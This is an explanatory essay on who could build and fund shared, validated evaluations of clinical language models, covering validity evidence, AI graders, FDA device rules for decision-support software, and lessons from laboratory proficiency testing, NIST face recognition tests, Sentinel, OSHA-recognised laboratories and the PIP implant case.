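# Governing shared, validated evaluation of medical AI: regulators, professional societies, health systems and developers

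## The parts of a shared evaluation pipeline and the bodies involved

Medical AI includes software that reads scans, predicts which patients will deteriorate, drafts notes and answers clinical questions. Developers, hospitals and regulators mostly test it separately, with their own cases and scoring, so a result from one place is hard to use in another. A shared evaluation pipeline is a set of test cases, scoring rules, graders, software and reporting rules that several institutions use. The main concern here is clinical language models, which are large language models (systems that take in and produce text) used for health care tasks. A test of such a model is validated when evidence shows that it measures what it is meant to measure and that its scores predict performance in care.

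A hospital might want software to summarise patient records so that a doctor meeting a patient for the first time does not have to read every earlier note. Two vendors might each offer a language model, one reporting an average score of 4.2 out of 5 on its own test and the other 4.5 on a different test. The hospital could not conclude from these scores that the second product is better, and published research on the same task shows why. Three papers scored AI-written summaries of clinical records on five-point scales: *AgenticSum* (2026), *DistillNote* (2025), and *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which introduced the PDSQI-9 rubric. Their evaluations had little else in common.

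| Test | What the graders score | Who grades |
|---|---|---|
| *AgenticSum* | Hallucination, factual consistency, completeness, coherence | An AI model, in whole numbers |
| *DistillNote* | Relevance, fabrication, clinical actionability | A different AI model, in fractions; two clinicians also compared summaries of 18 admission notes |
| PDSQI-9 | Nine attributes, among them accuracy, thoroughness, citations and stigmatising language | Seven physicians with common training |

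In *AgenticSum*, 5 is the worst mark on the hallucination scale but the best on the other three. A vendor can also expect a better score from the same model if it tests on patients with short records, because marks for thoroughness in the PDSQI-9 study fell as the notes grew longer (a correlation of −0.31). To compare its two candidates, the hospital would have to run both on the same cases and have the same graders score them under the same rubric.

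### The parts of a pipeline and how to validate them

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) takes its account of validity from psychological testing, where nobody can directly observe what is being tested. Its main example is a depression questionnaire. Criterion validity is how well the scores match an external measure, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Content validity is how fully the questions cover depression. One study found that the questionnaire fully captured six of the nine diagnostic criteria of its day and left out agitation. Construct validity means that differences in score come from differences in depression itself. Tests of language models need the same kinds of evidence, and each part of an evaluation pipeline can undermine it.

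A pipeline starts with the choice of task. The PDSQI-9 researchers defined theirs narrowly as summarising the notes of three to five earlier visits, excluding psychiatry notes, for a clinician about to see the patient in an office appointment. A good score on that task is weak evidence about a discharge summary from a psychiatric ward. Most tests define their tasks more loosely. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method). They found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, and that fewer than 10% used a complete real-world task. Validating a task means showing that clinicians do this work in this form and stating what the definition excludes.

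Test cases are a sample of the inputs the software might receive, so evaluators need evidence that the sample resembles the patients it represents. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from readily accessible data. An early Stanford review of more than 80 clinical foundation models (general-purpose models on which developers build specific products) found that developers had not tested roughly half of the clinical language models on any clinical text. Much of the clinical text used to test the others came from a single hospital's intensive care unit.

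Licensing-exam questions have been the other convenient source, and Alaa and colleagues measured how well one set, MedQA, predicts performance on real records. They matched each question to ten patients at an academic medical centre whose notes involved the same drug or diagnosis, then gave both to the same models. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions and 28% of the real cases correctly. Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%, which reversed the ranking. When GPT-4 answered an exam question correctly, it was still right on only 29% of the matching patients. These are old models, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and the researchers acknowledge that a shared diagnosis may be a poor way to pair an exam vignette with a patient. I would not use the numbers to judge current products. The procedure is the useful part, because a hospital with records could repeat it on other benchmarks.

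Cases also lose their value once developers have seen them, because a model's training data may include them or its developer may have tuned it to them. The usual remedy is a held-back test set that developers never see, so someone other than a developer has to keep it.

The pipeline also needs a standard for a right answer. Exam questions have an answer key, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on exact matching. A summary has no single correct wording, so graders need a rubric. Nine specialists, three of them physicians, developed one such rubric, PDSQI-9, over three rounds from an older instrument designed for notes written by doctors. To check that it could separate good summaries from bad, the researchers compared physicians' scores for summaries from GPT-4o with clean instructions and from two smaller models instructed to include errors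 and omissions. The scores clearly separated the two groups, but this was an easy distinction. A hospital choosing between two competent products needs a rubric that detects much smaller differences. The study did not test whether PDSQI-9 can do this, or whether higher-scoring summaries led to better care.

Graders also need validating, chiefly by measuring whether they agree. The seven physicians made 779 evaluations, and their intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability on which 1 is perfect, was 0.867. That figure is for the average of several physicians' scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual graders after allowing for chance, was 0.575, and only 0.146 for comprehensibility. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of an average into that of one grader. For five graders, it gives 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867), or about 0.57. A hospital that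 asks a single doctor to score both vendors' summaries should expect reliability of about 0.57. Junior physicians took a median of about 11 minutes per evaluation, so scoring 200 summaries from each vendor would take one of them about 73 hours.

An AI grader removes most of that cost. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave the PDSQI-9 rubric to several language models and compared their scores with the physicians'. The best model, o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI grader of answers to surgical patients' questions agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time.

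But the choice of grader can change the score considerably. On one summary, o3-mini gave 2 out of 5 for synthesis, the same as the physicians' median, and GPT-4o gave 5. When Croxford and colleagues had several copies of o3-mini confer, the group's score for organisation was 5, whereas the physicians' median and the score from a single copy were both 3. The effect of a prompt can also depend on the model. The best o3-mini result used five worked examples, but *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI graders in health care, reports that such examples made GPT-4o a worse grader. Testers therefore have to recheck a grader's agreement with clinicians whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes.

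The software that runs the test feeds each case to the model, collects the reply and sends it to the grader. It also fixes the prompt, the length limit and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. In the PDSQI-9 study, GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0.05 and the two smaller models at 1.0. The difference did no harm there because the researchers wanted outputs of varying quality, but it would make a comparison between products unfair. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a particular output format, which a model can get wrong even when the substance is right. They recommend testing format separately and checking any program that extracts the answers. The software passes if two institutions that run the same model on the same cases get the same scores, within a known margin.

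The report must then give the model version, the cases, the rubric, the grader and the margin of error so that an outsider can judge the results. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without a margin of error, the hospital cannot tell whether 4.5 is better than 4.2, and one hospital seldom has enough cases to settle a small difference. The practical way to check a report is to ask whether another institution could repeat the test from it.

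An evaluation describes a product only as it was when tested. Vendors revise their prompts, and many products rest on a foundation model that another company updates. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such outside updates. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarises the paper in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A pipeline needs a rule for which changes trigger a new test. Testers can validate that rule by planting known faults in a product and checking whether the repeat test detects them. The test cases also need updating because new drugs and changing patient populations make a fixed set less relevant.

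### What each party has and lacks

Developers know the product best. They have the model and its settings and can run a large test cheaply, but they also gain from a high score. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) relays a warning from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, that developers can optimise a model for a particular test. Developers who build on somebody else's foundation model may also know little about how its maker trained it.

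Hospitals hold the records and run the workflow in which the software must perform. Only they can do local validation, which tests the product on the patients and routines of the place that will use it, but many have few staff to spare for it. Tobey and colleagues describe a network to support providers that cannot evaluate their own tools, piloted by the Health AI Partnership, a collaboration led by Duke University's health innovation institute. Privacy rules also make hospitals reluctant to send records out. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals keep their data, check public benchmarks against it and report only the results of those checks. This would address the privacy problem but not the staff shortage.

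Professional societies, the membership bodies of the medical specialties, write many of the guidelines that define good care. A cardiology society could specify what a summary for a cardiologist must contain, and doctors would probably take a rubric with its backing seriously, but the society cannot force a vendor to submit its product for evaluation. State medical boards have legal power over physicians' licences, but not directly over software.

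The FDA can keep a product off the US market, but its power over software depends on whether the software is a medical device. Software that summarizes patient records is a borderline case.

### When US law treats software as a device

FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* sets out the definition in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body by means other than chemical action or metabolism. Software can qualify. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, meaning its general purpose. This test fits language models poorly because one product can have so many uses.

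Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions falls outside it if the maker intends the software to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-type diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
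3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains the agency's current interpretation of these conditions. FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace guidance from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions that were not in the statute.

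The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device, along with software that gave a risk score for a specific disease. It still holds that a specific directive goes beyond supporting a professional, but it now intends not to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives the example of a program that predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Enforcement discretion covers this program, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because the FDA considers a doctor under such time pressure unlikely to be able to review the reasoning.

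Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made these changes without seeking public comment and can withdraw the discretion later. They also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that it is unclear how a maker would prove that only one option is appropriate.

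The guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that are not devices, provided all four conditions hold. If the hospital's two summarisers only condense records for doctors, they would therefore probably reach it without premarket review, the FDA's assessment of a device before sale. The agency recommends, but does not require, that makers describe their data and validation studies in plain language so that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation, and this advice prescribes no common test. A program that searches the same record for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, however, and so is one that gives treatment recommendations to patients. Hardian Health considers the status of broad products such as OpenEvidence, in which users can type almost any clinical question, unsettled.

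Software that is a medical device may still need no review, since the FDA exempts most of the lowest-risk devices. Most high-risk devices need premarket approval. Most moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) route, which the FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* explains. The maker picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent, though not necessarily identical, in intended use, design, performance and other characteristics. Novel devices of low to moderate risk can take a separate route called De Novo.

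A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA found a product equivalent to its predicate. It does not show a hospital how the product compares with a competitor, which may have used a different predicate and different test data. Tobey and colleagues quote a 2025 JAMA summit report noting that clearance does not necessarily require evidence of better clinical outcomes. The FDA's non-binding August 2026 paper raises the idea of assessing generative AI devices by their competencies, somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians.

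### Who pays for a shared test

Building a pipeline takes physicians' hours, secure storage for secret test cases and people to rerun the test after updates. Once a result is public, every hospital can use it, including those that paid nothing, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Economists call this a public goods problem and expect too little of the good to be produced. Selling the results would recover some of the cost, but hospitals that could not afford them would again have only vendors' own scores to compare.

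Developers have the strongest commercial reason to pay for shared evaluation, but their funding creates a conflict of interest. A funder can influence a test without changing any scores, by steering it towards tasks its product does well or patients with short, tidy records. PDSQI-9 is a mild example. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, is listed among the affiliations on both the original study and Croxford and colleagues' work on AI graders, and the example grading prompt is in an Epic open-source repository. Croxford and colleagues note that established record vendors are developing summarisation tools. Outsiders can inspect the rubric and the prompt, which is a real safeguard, but they would still want to know who decides on the next version, especially if they sell a rival summariser.

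Hospitals could pool their money, but those with the fewest staff would have the least to contribute and perhaps the least say over which patients the cases represent. Public funding or a legal requirement would spread the cost more widely. But the FDA can require premarket evidence only for devices, and the two summarisers the hospital is choosing between are probably not devices.

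## How other fields built shared testing, from clinical laboratories to face recognition

Other fields have had to decide who holds the test material, who pays for it and what happens to a participant that does badly. Five of their systems are relevant to the hospital's choice between two summarisers. US clinical laboratories analyse identical samples supplied from outside, and a US standards agency runs face recognition software on photographs the developers never see. The FDA checks drug safety by sending queries to insurers and health systems, which keep their own records. The US workplace safety regulator and the European Union both leave product checks to private bodies, and the European arrangement failed badly with one brand of breast implant.

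### Proficiency testing of clinical laboratories

Proficiency testing means sending identical blind samples to many laboratories to check whether each reports correct results. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) traces it to 1946, when volunteer laboratories in three states ran blood tests on 12 samples. Their results differed substantially, and most were unsatisfactory. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional society for doctors who specialise in laboratory medicine, responded by setting up the first voluntary programme. Federal law made participation compulsory for some laboratories in the 1960s.

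Some laboratories then reportedly learned to do well on the test without doing better work. They averaged several analyses of each test sample, gave the samples to their best analyst, or compared answers with another laboratory before submitting them. After renewed concern about quality, including errors in smear tests for cervical cancer, Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The law and its regulations banned these practices and required many more laboratories to be tested. About 35,967 had to enrol as of January 2020, according to *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that administers the law.

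CMS approves outside programmes to supply the samples, score the answers and report the scores to both the laboratory and CMS. There were 15 such programmes in 2007, run by CAP, several state health departments and others. *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that laboratories buy the samples and also pay CMS a fee every two years.

Federal regulations set most of the design of proficiency testing. *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires at least five samples per round and, for most tests, at least three rounds a year. It also limits how far a result may be from the target value. For blood glucose, the limit is 8% of the target or 6 mg/dL, whichever is larger, so the 6 mg/dL limit applies to targets below 75 mg/dL. The following example of a round uses invented targets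 and results.

| Target (mg/dL) | Acceptable range | Laboratory's result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 to 56 | 53 | Correct |
| 90 | 82.8 to 97.2 | 95 | Correct |
| 120 | 110.4 to 129.6 | 131 | Wrong |
| 200 | 184 to 216 | 207 | Correct |
| 300 | 276 to 324 | 290 | Correct |

The laboratory scores four out of five, or 80%, which is the pass mark for most tests, though transfusion medicine requires 100%. If it had reported 330 for the last sample, it would have scored 60% and failed. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests* would then require it to correct the problem, train its staff as needed and keep a record of the remedy for two years. A second failure on glucose in either of the next two rounds would make its performance "unsuccessful", which can lead to sanctions. A laboratory that skips a round scores zero unless it had suspended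 patient testing and meets certain other conditions.

Five samples can reveal a large, steady error but will often miss an occasional one. With the targets above, an instrument that read 9% too high would get only the lowest sample right and score 20%, while one that read 7% too high would score 100%. If each of a laboratory's results had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, its chance of passing a round would be 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 74%, and its chance of failing at least two rounds out of three would be about 17%. The scheme relies on repeated testing over years and on inspectors who look for patterns in past scores.

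The test would also mean little if laboratories gave its samples special treatment. The rule reproduced by FindLaw requires the usual staff to test them alongside patients' samples, by the usual method and the usual number of times. Staff may not discuss results with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory that intentionally sends a test sample elsewhere for analysis may lose its certificate for at least a year. Staff can still often recognise the samples, because they tend to come in different containers and some are freeze-dried.

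#### Enforcement and the College of American Pathologists

CMS can revoke a laboratory's certificate, stop its Medicare payments or limit the tests it performs, and it can impose lesser penalties such as fines and on-site monitoring, but it seldom does. GAO found that between 1998 and 2004 CMS proposed sanctions against more than 9,000 laboratories, for serious deficiencies of all kinds, and imposed them on 501. Most of the others corrected the problem during a grace period, which CMS considers the proper outcome. That argument is weaker for the 274 laboratories that had the same serious deficiency at consecutive inspections, only 30 of which were sanctioned. One accrediting body concluded that three laboratories had cheated by sending test samples elsewhere, and all three continued testing without a sanction.

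CAP sells proficiency tests and also accredits laboratories, which can choose its inspection instead of a state agency's. It had accredited more than 8,100 laboratories worldwide by the end of 2023, according to CAP's *Leading Laboratory Quality*. Its inspectors are mostly volunteers from other accredited laboratories. They know the work, but GAO found that two-thirds of recent volunteers had had no formal training as inspectors in the previous three to five years. Until April 2006, CAP's policy also allowed competing laboratories to inspect each other. CAP told GAO it was introducing compulsory training and unannounced inspections.

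The society kept the test up to date much better than the government did. The government fixed its list of substances for compulsory testing in 1992. By 2005 CAP was monitoring its laboratories' scores on 423 substances, only 97 of which were on that list. The missing ones included troponin, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks, and haemoglobin A1c, which they use to monitor diabetes. Federal agencies proposed a revised list in 2019 and issued the final rule in 2022, and the new requirements took effect in July 2024. By then, accreditation by a professional society had already required many laboratories to take part in wider testing. A test of clinical language models that changed only through federal rulemaking would quickly go out of date.

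The federal government is now reconsidering the laboratory rules more broadly. CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have asked for comments on possible updates, including on artificial intelligence, according to ADLM, a professional society for laboratory medicine. CAP's *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) argues for preserving quality and safety without unnecessary burdens on laboratories.

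#### Evidence that laboratories improved

Laboratories became better at proficiency tests. *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States* (Edson, 2005) compared failure rates in 1994, the first year of the wider requirement, with those in 2004 among customers of one testing programme, mainly doctors' offices, clinics and small hospitals. Failures on cholesterol fell from nearly 19% to 3.2%, and failures on positive urine cultures from 35% to 7.3%. Edson worked for the programme, which had an interest in reporting better results, but Peterson and colleagues also cite a federal review that found improvement on most tests.

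It is harder to show that patients' results improved. Peterson and colleagues found no single study that unequivocally showed fewer errors on routine patient samples. Scores may have risen partly because weak laboratories gave up tests they kept failing, and partly because laboratories got used to the forms. GAO found that repeated failures became more common at larger institutions. Between 1999 and 2003, the share of laboratories with repeated failures rose from 4.1% to 6.8% among those that CAP inspected, and from 6.6% to 7.8% among those inspected by another body that mostly covers hospitals.

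There are still good reasons to think the testing helped. In one CAP study, half of the investigations into repeated failures found and corrected a technical problem, such as a faulty instrument or method. Laboratory managers also use the scores to compare instruments, and Peterson and colleagues report that methods with large errors tend to lose customers unless the manufacturer improves them. *Global Performance of Human Papillomavirus Typing, Screening, and Evaluation* describes a more recent improvement in an international testing scheme for laboratories that identify types of the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The share of fully correct sets of results rose from 26.0% in 2008 to 81.1% in 2024, with a sharp drop in 2019. Over the same period, the share of results from commercial kits rose from 60.0% to 88.8%, so better kits, possibly a result of this market pressure, may explain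 some of the gain.

Most US laboratories are outside the system because Congress exempted those that perform only "waived" tests, which the government considers simple enough to carry little risk of error. These laboratories held 80% of certificates in May 2023, according to CMS's *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type* (2023). Peterson and colleagues question the exemption because the most common waived test is blood glucose, and a wrong reading could lead a doctor to give or withhold a diabetes drug. Similarly, US device law does not require FDA review of software that summarises records for doctors, because its function looks simple, though an error could still harm a patient.

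### Face recognition tests at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software directly, which makes its face recognition evaluations the closest technical model for testing AI products. In the simplest test, identity verification, the software judges whether two photographs show the same person. NIST already knows the answer, so it can count the matches the software misses and the strangers it wrongly accepts.

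Developers of face recognition software submit it to NIST, which tests it on images it holds back from them. For a test on video, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* asks developers to fit their software to a published programming interface, run it through a validation package, encrypt the result and send NIST a download link. NIST then runs every submission on the same material. The photographs it uses include visa pictures and police mugshots, and NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that some tests compare two different types of image because passport gates have to do the same.

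The US government pays for NIST's face recognition evaluation. Developers from any country can enter for free, though they pay to prepare their own software. No law requires them to take part, but Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* reports that many public and private buyers expect a NIST result and some contracts require one. Vendors that don't take part risk losing those sales.

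NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous entry and requires developers to agree that NIST will publish their results under their names, so a vendor cannot hide a poor score. NIST relies on this publicity rather than on a pass mark or a licence that it could withdraw. In the main tracks, NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four months. This keeps the workload manageable and limits how much a developer can learn about the hidden images by making small changes to its software and comparing scores.

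Because NIST holds both the software and the photographs, it can investigate questions that vendors might prefer to avoid. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* records that in December 2019 the agency published measurements of how the accuracy of nearly 200 algorithms differed between demographic groups. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces far more often than white faces. Buyers could not have learned this from an overall accuracy score, and few have enough labelled photographs to measure it themselves.

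Face recognition has become much more accurate, but testing explains only part of the improvement. ID Tech Wire attributes the past decade's gains to convolutional neural networks, a type of image-processing model that works better with poor lighting and turned heads. NIST was already testing between 2010 and 2013, when accuracy improved far less. Its evaluations did let buyers see which vendors had adopted the new methods successfully, and that kind of comparison would be enough for the hospital with two summarisers.

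### The FDA's Sentinel system

Sentinel addresses a problem NIST does not have, because the records needed for a test are private and belong to many organisations. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for monitoring the safety of drugs already in use. The FDA began with a pilot called Mini-Sentinel and moved to the full system in 2016. Sentinel's data partners are mostly health insurers and health systems.

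Each partner first converts a copy of its records into a common format, so that a prescription or a hospital admission is stored in the same way everywhere. A coordinating centre then writes a query as a computer program, which might identify patients who started a drug and count how many later went to hospital with bleeding. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall, keeps patients' full records there, and returns summary results for the centre to combine. Several groups later adapted this approach to medical AI by sending models to hospitals to be tested on their data, a method known as federated evaluation.

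The FDA pays for the system, partly with fees from drug companies, and the partners take part under contract. The system tests drugs, and after a bad result the manufacturer may have to change a warning label or run a further study. The partners face no comparable penalty. The centre checks their data whenever they update it and asks them to correct errors.

Sentinel has given the FDA quick answers to particular questions, but a large shared dataset can still give misleading answers. After the anticoagulant dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A Mini-Sentinel analysis in 2012 suggested that bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative, but it did not adjust for differences between the two groups. A later FDA study of Medicare patients adjusted for such differences and found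 fewer strokes with dabigatran but more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines. A network that runs the same language model test in 20 hospitals could produce similarly misleading results if one product were used on sicker patients.

### Private laboratories for workplace equipment

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, delegates testing to private laboratories. Under its rules, employers may use certain types of equipment, many of them electrical, only if a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory has certified them. OSHA set up the recognition programme in 1988, and the best-known laboratory in it is UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories.

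OSHA assesses each laboratory and recognises it to certify products only under named standards. The laboratory tests samples of a product against the relevant standard and, if they pass, allows the manufacturer to use the laboratory's mark. It also inspects the factory from time to time to check that its products match the samples. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays for its work, and the laboratory pays for OSHA's assessments and audits.

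A product that fails gets no mark, and an employer that uses it anyway may face a penalty. OSHA can withdraw its recognition of a laboratory that does poor work. The rules require laboratories to be independent of the manufacturers and employers concerned, but laboratories still depend on manufacturers as customers. A detailed standard limits how much a laboratory can favor them, because another laboratory can repeat the test and expose a false pass.

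Evidence that the programme itself prevents injuries is weak, because wiring codes, equipment design and the standards all changed over the same decades and there is no obvious comparison group of workplaces. The programme's practical advantage is that a mark from any recognised laboratory satisfies the rule, so an employer does not need the expertise to judge the test. Hospitals without AI specialists would value a similar mark, but they could not use it to tell which of two passing products was better.

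### European notified bodies and the PIP implants

The European Union (EU) gives private organisations more discretion. A manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body before it can apply the CE mark to a medium- or high-risk medical device and sell it in the EU. Notified bodies are organisations, mostly private firms, that national governments designate to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. Notified bodies now also assess some medical AI.

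Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under this system. The German firm TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's design documents and quality system and visited its factory. The documents described an approved medical silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that it had not declared. Its staff knew about visits in advance and hid the evidence. French surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines and devices regulator visited the factory and uncovered the fraud, and France took the implants off the market. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received them.

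A British expert review later found that PIP implants were considerably more likely to rupture than other brands, but found no evidence of long-term toxicity. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not generally require a notified body to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect the manufacturer's business records, but did require it to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court still found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, partly because purchase records would have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel.

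TÜV Rheinland relied on documents and announced visits, and did not routinely test samples of the implants surgeons were using. This was a more serious weakness than being paid by PIP, the company it examined, since US laboratories also pay the programmes that test them. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits. The case does not show how notified bodies perform on average, and there is little systematic evidence on whether their checks make devices safer.

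### Funding, compulsion and sanctions compared

| System | Holder of the test material | Who pays | What compels participation | Result of a failure | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory proficiency testing | Approved testing programmes | Laboratories | Federal law, except for waived tests | Retraining, then possible limits on testing | Better test scores; effect on patients' results unproven |
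| NIST face tests | NIST | US government | Buyers' demands | A poor score published by name | Large accuracy gains, credited mainly to neural networks |
| Sentinel | Insurers and health systems | FDA, partly from industry fees | Contracts with data partners | New warning or study for the drug | Useful answers about some drugs |
| OSHA-recognised laboratories | Private laboratories | Manufacturers | Workplace safety rules | No mark | Hard to separate from other safety measures |
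| EU notified bodies | Manufacturers supply files and products | Manufacturers | EU device law | No certificate, so no legal sale | Little systematic evidence; PIP a major failure |

Three of these systems charge the party being tested, which is the cheapest arrangement for the public. The harm this does depends on how much discretion the tester has. A proficiency testing programme cannot please a laboratory by changing the acceptable range for glucose, because federal regulations fix it, and the score goes to CMS as well as to the laboratory. A notified body has to judge whether a manufacturer's evidence is good enough, and outsiders would find a lenient judgement much harder to detect. Scoring a clinical summary also depends largely on judgement, so payment by vendors would be riskier there than in a chemistry test.

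The law can force unwilling participants to join, but only if a regulator has authority over the product. The FDA probably lacks that authority over the two summarisers. NIST's experience suggests that buyers can instead demand a test result as a condition of sale. A single small hospital could not insist on this, but a group of large health systems probably could. They would have to agree on the same test, or vendors would face more tests whose results nobody can compare.

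Severe sanctions are awkward for regulators to impose. CMS rarely closes a laboratory, and in some places a closure would leave patients without a nearby service. NIST publishes vendors' scores and lets buyers judge them, so it does not have to decide whether a vendor deserves punishment. This works only if buyers can understand the results and have an alternative to buy. A hospital tied to one electronic record vendor may have few alternatives.

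### What carries over to clinical language models

A summary of ten years of medical notes has no single correct answer, unlike a blood glucose test or a decision about whether two photographs show the same person. Laboratory testing does, however, have a method for grading answers that depend on judgement. When a laboratory names a bacterium, the rules in the eCFR require the testing programme to compare its answer with one agreed on by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participants. The programme must try both comparisons before it leaves a sample ungraded. A testing body for medical AI could likewise ask ten clinicians what a good summary must contain and drop the cases on which they disagree. The seven physicians who scored summaries with the PDSQI-9 rubric agreed only moderately as individuals, so such a rule might remove many cases. It would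 probably remove the hardest ones, on which a hospital most needs to compare products.

Parts of a clinical answer can still be checked against a firm reference. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* describes a programme that scores how well laboratories detect abnormal substances and interpret the pattern as a diagnosis. Across four tests, sensitivity was 88.2% to 93.4% for detection and 82.4% to 91.0% for diagnosis. Performance was lower when the findings were subtle. The testers could score the interpretation because each sample had an expected diagnosis. Testers of an AI summariser could similarly put a penicillin allergy and a recently stopped anticoagulant into a test record and check whether the summary reports both correctly.

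Bacteriology also has a simple way to penalise invented findings. If a sample contains one organism and the laboratory reports that organism plus another that is not there, its score is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The same formula would halve the mark of a summary that listed a patient's one active diagnosis and added a false one. But it counts all errors equally, and a false cancer diagnosis matters more than a false record of hay fever. Testers would need to weight errors by their clinical seriousness, and they would still need a rubric for the summary's organisation and emphasis.

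Agreement among products is a poor substitute for a reference answer. Some laboratory programmes compare each result with the average for laboratories that use the same instrument, which hides any error those instruments share. Peterson and colleagues give cholesterol and haemoglobin A1c as examples where this could affect treatment. Many health care products are built on the same few foundation models, so they may also share errors. An AI grader built on the same model as the product it grades may miss those errors.

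CLIA has to cover tens of thousands of laboratories because each has its own staff and instruments, but copies of the same software version can be identical. One central test could cover what those copies have in common, and each hospital would then check only the effect of its own records, settings and workflow. The central result would hold only until the next update, however, and three rounds of testing a year would be too few for a product that changes faster than a laboratory's methods.

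Testers also have to make sure they are examining the product hospitals use. A vendor could submit a more expensive model for the test than the one it supplies to customers, much as PIP described one gel and used another. If a hospital runs a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, a digital fingerprint can show that the file has not changed. A customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot make that check. Testers could instead send some test cases unannounced through an ordinary hospital account, in keeping with the laboratory rule about treating test samples like patients' samples. The cases would have to look like real records, and the hospital's contract would have to allow it.

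NIST's method of secrecy is also difficult to copy when models are used over the internet. Developers of face recognition software give NIST a program to run on its own computers. The makers of the largest language models may refuse to do this, and a tester who uses their models over the internet sends every secret case to the vendor's servers. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep the cases, but the tester could not easily check. Laboratory programmes avoid much of this problem by sending new samples in each round, so the answers need to stay secret only until the deadline. Doing the same for clinical summaries would take a lot of physicians' time. At 11 minutes per evaluation, three yearly rounds of 200 new cases for each of two vendors would take about 220 hours, not including the time needed to write the cases.

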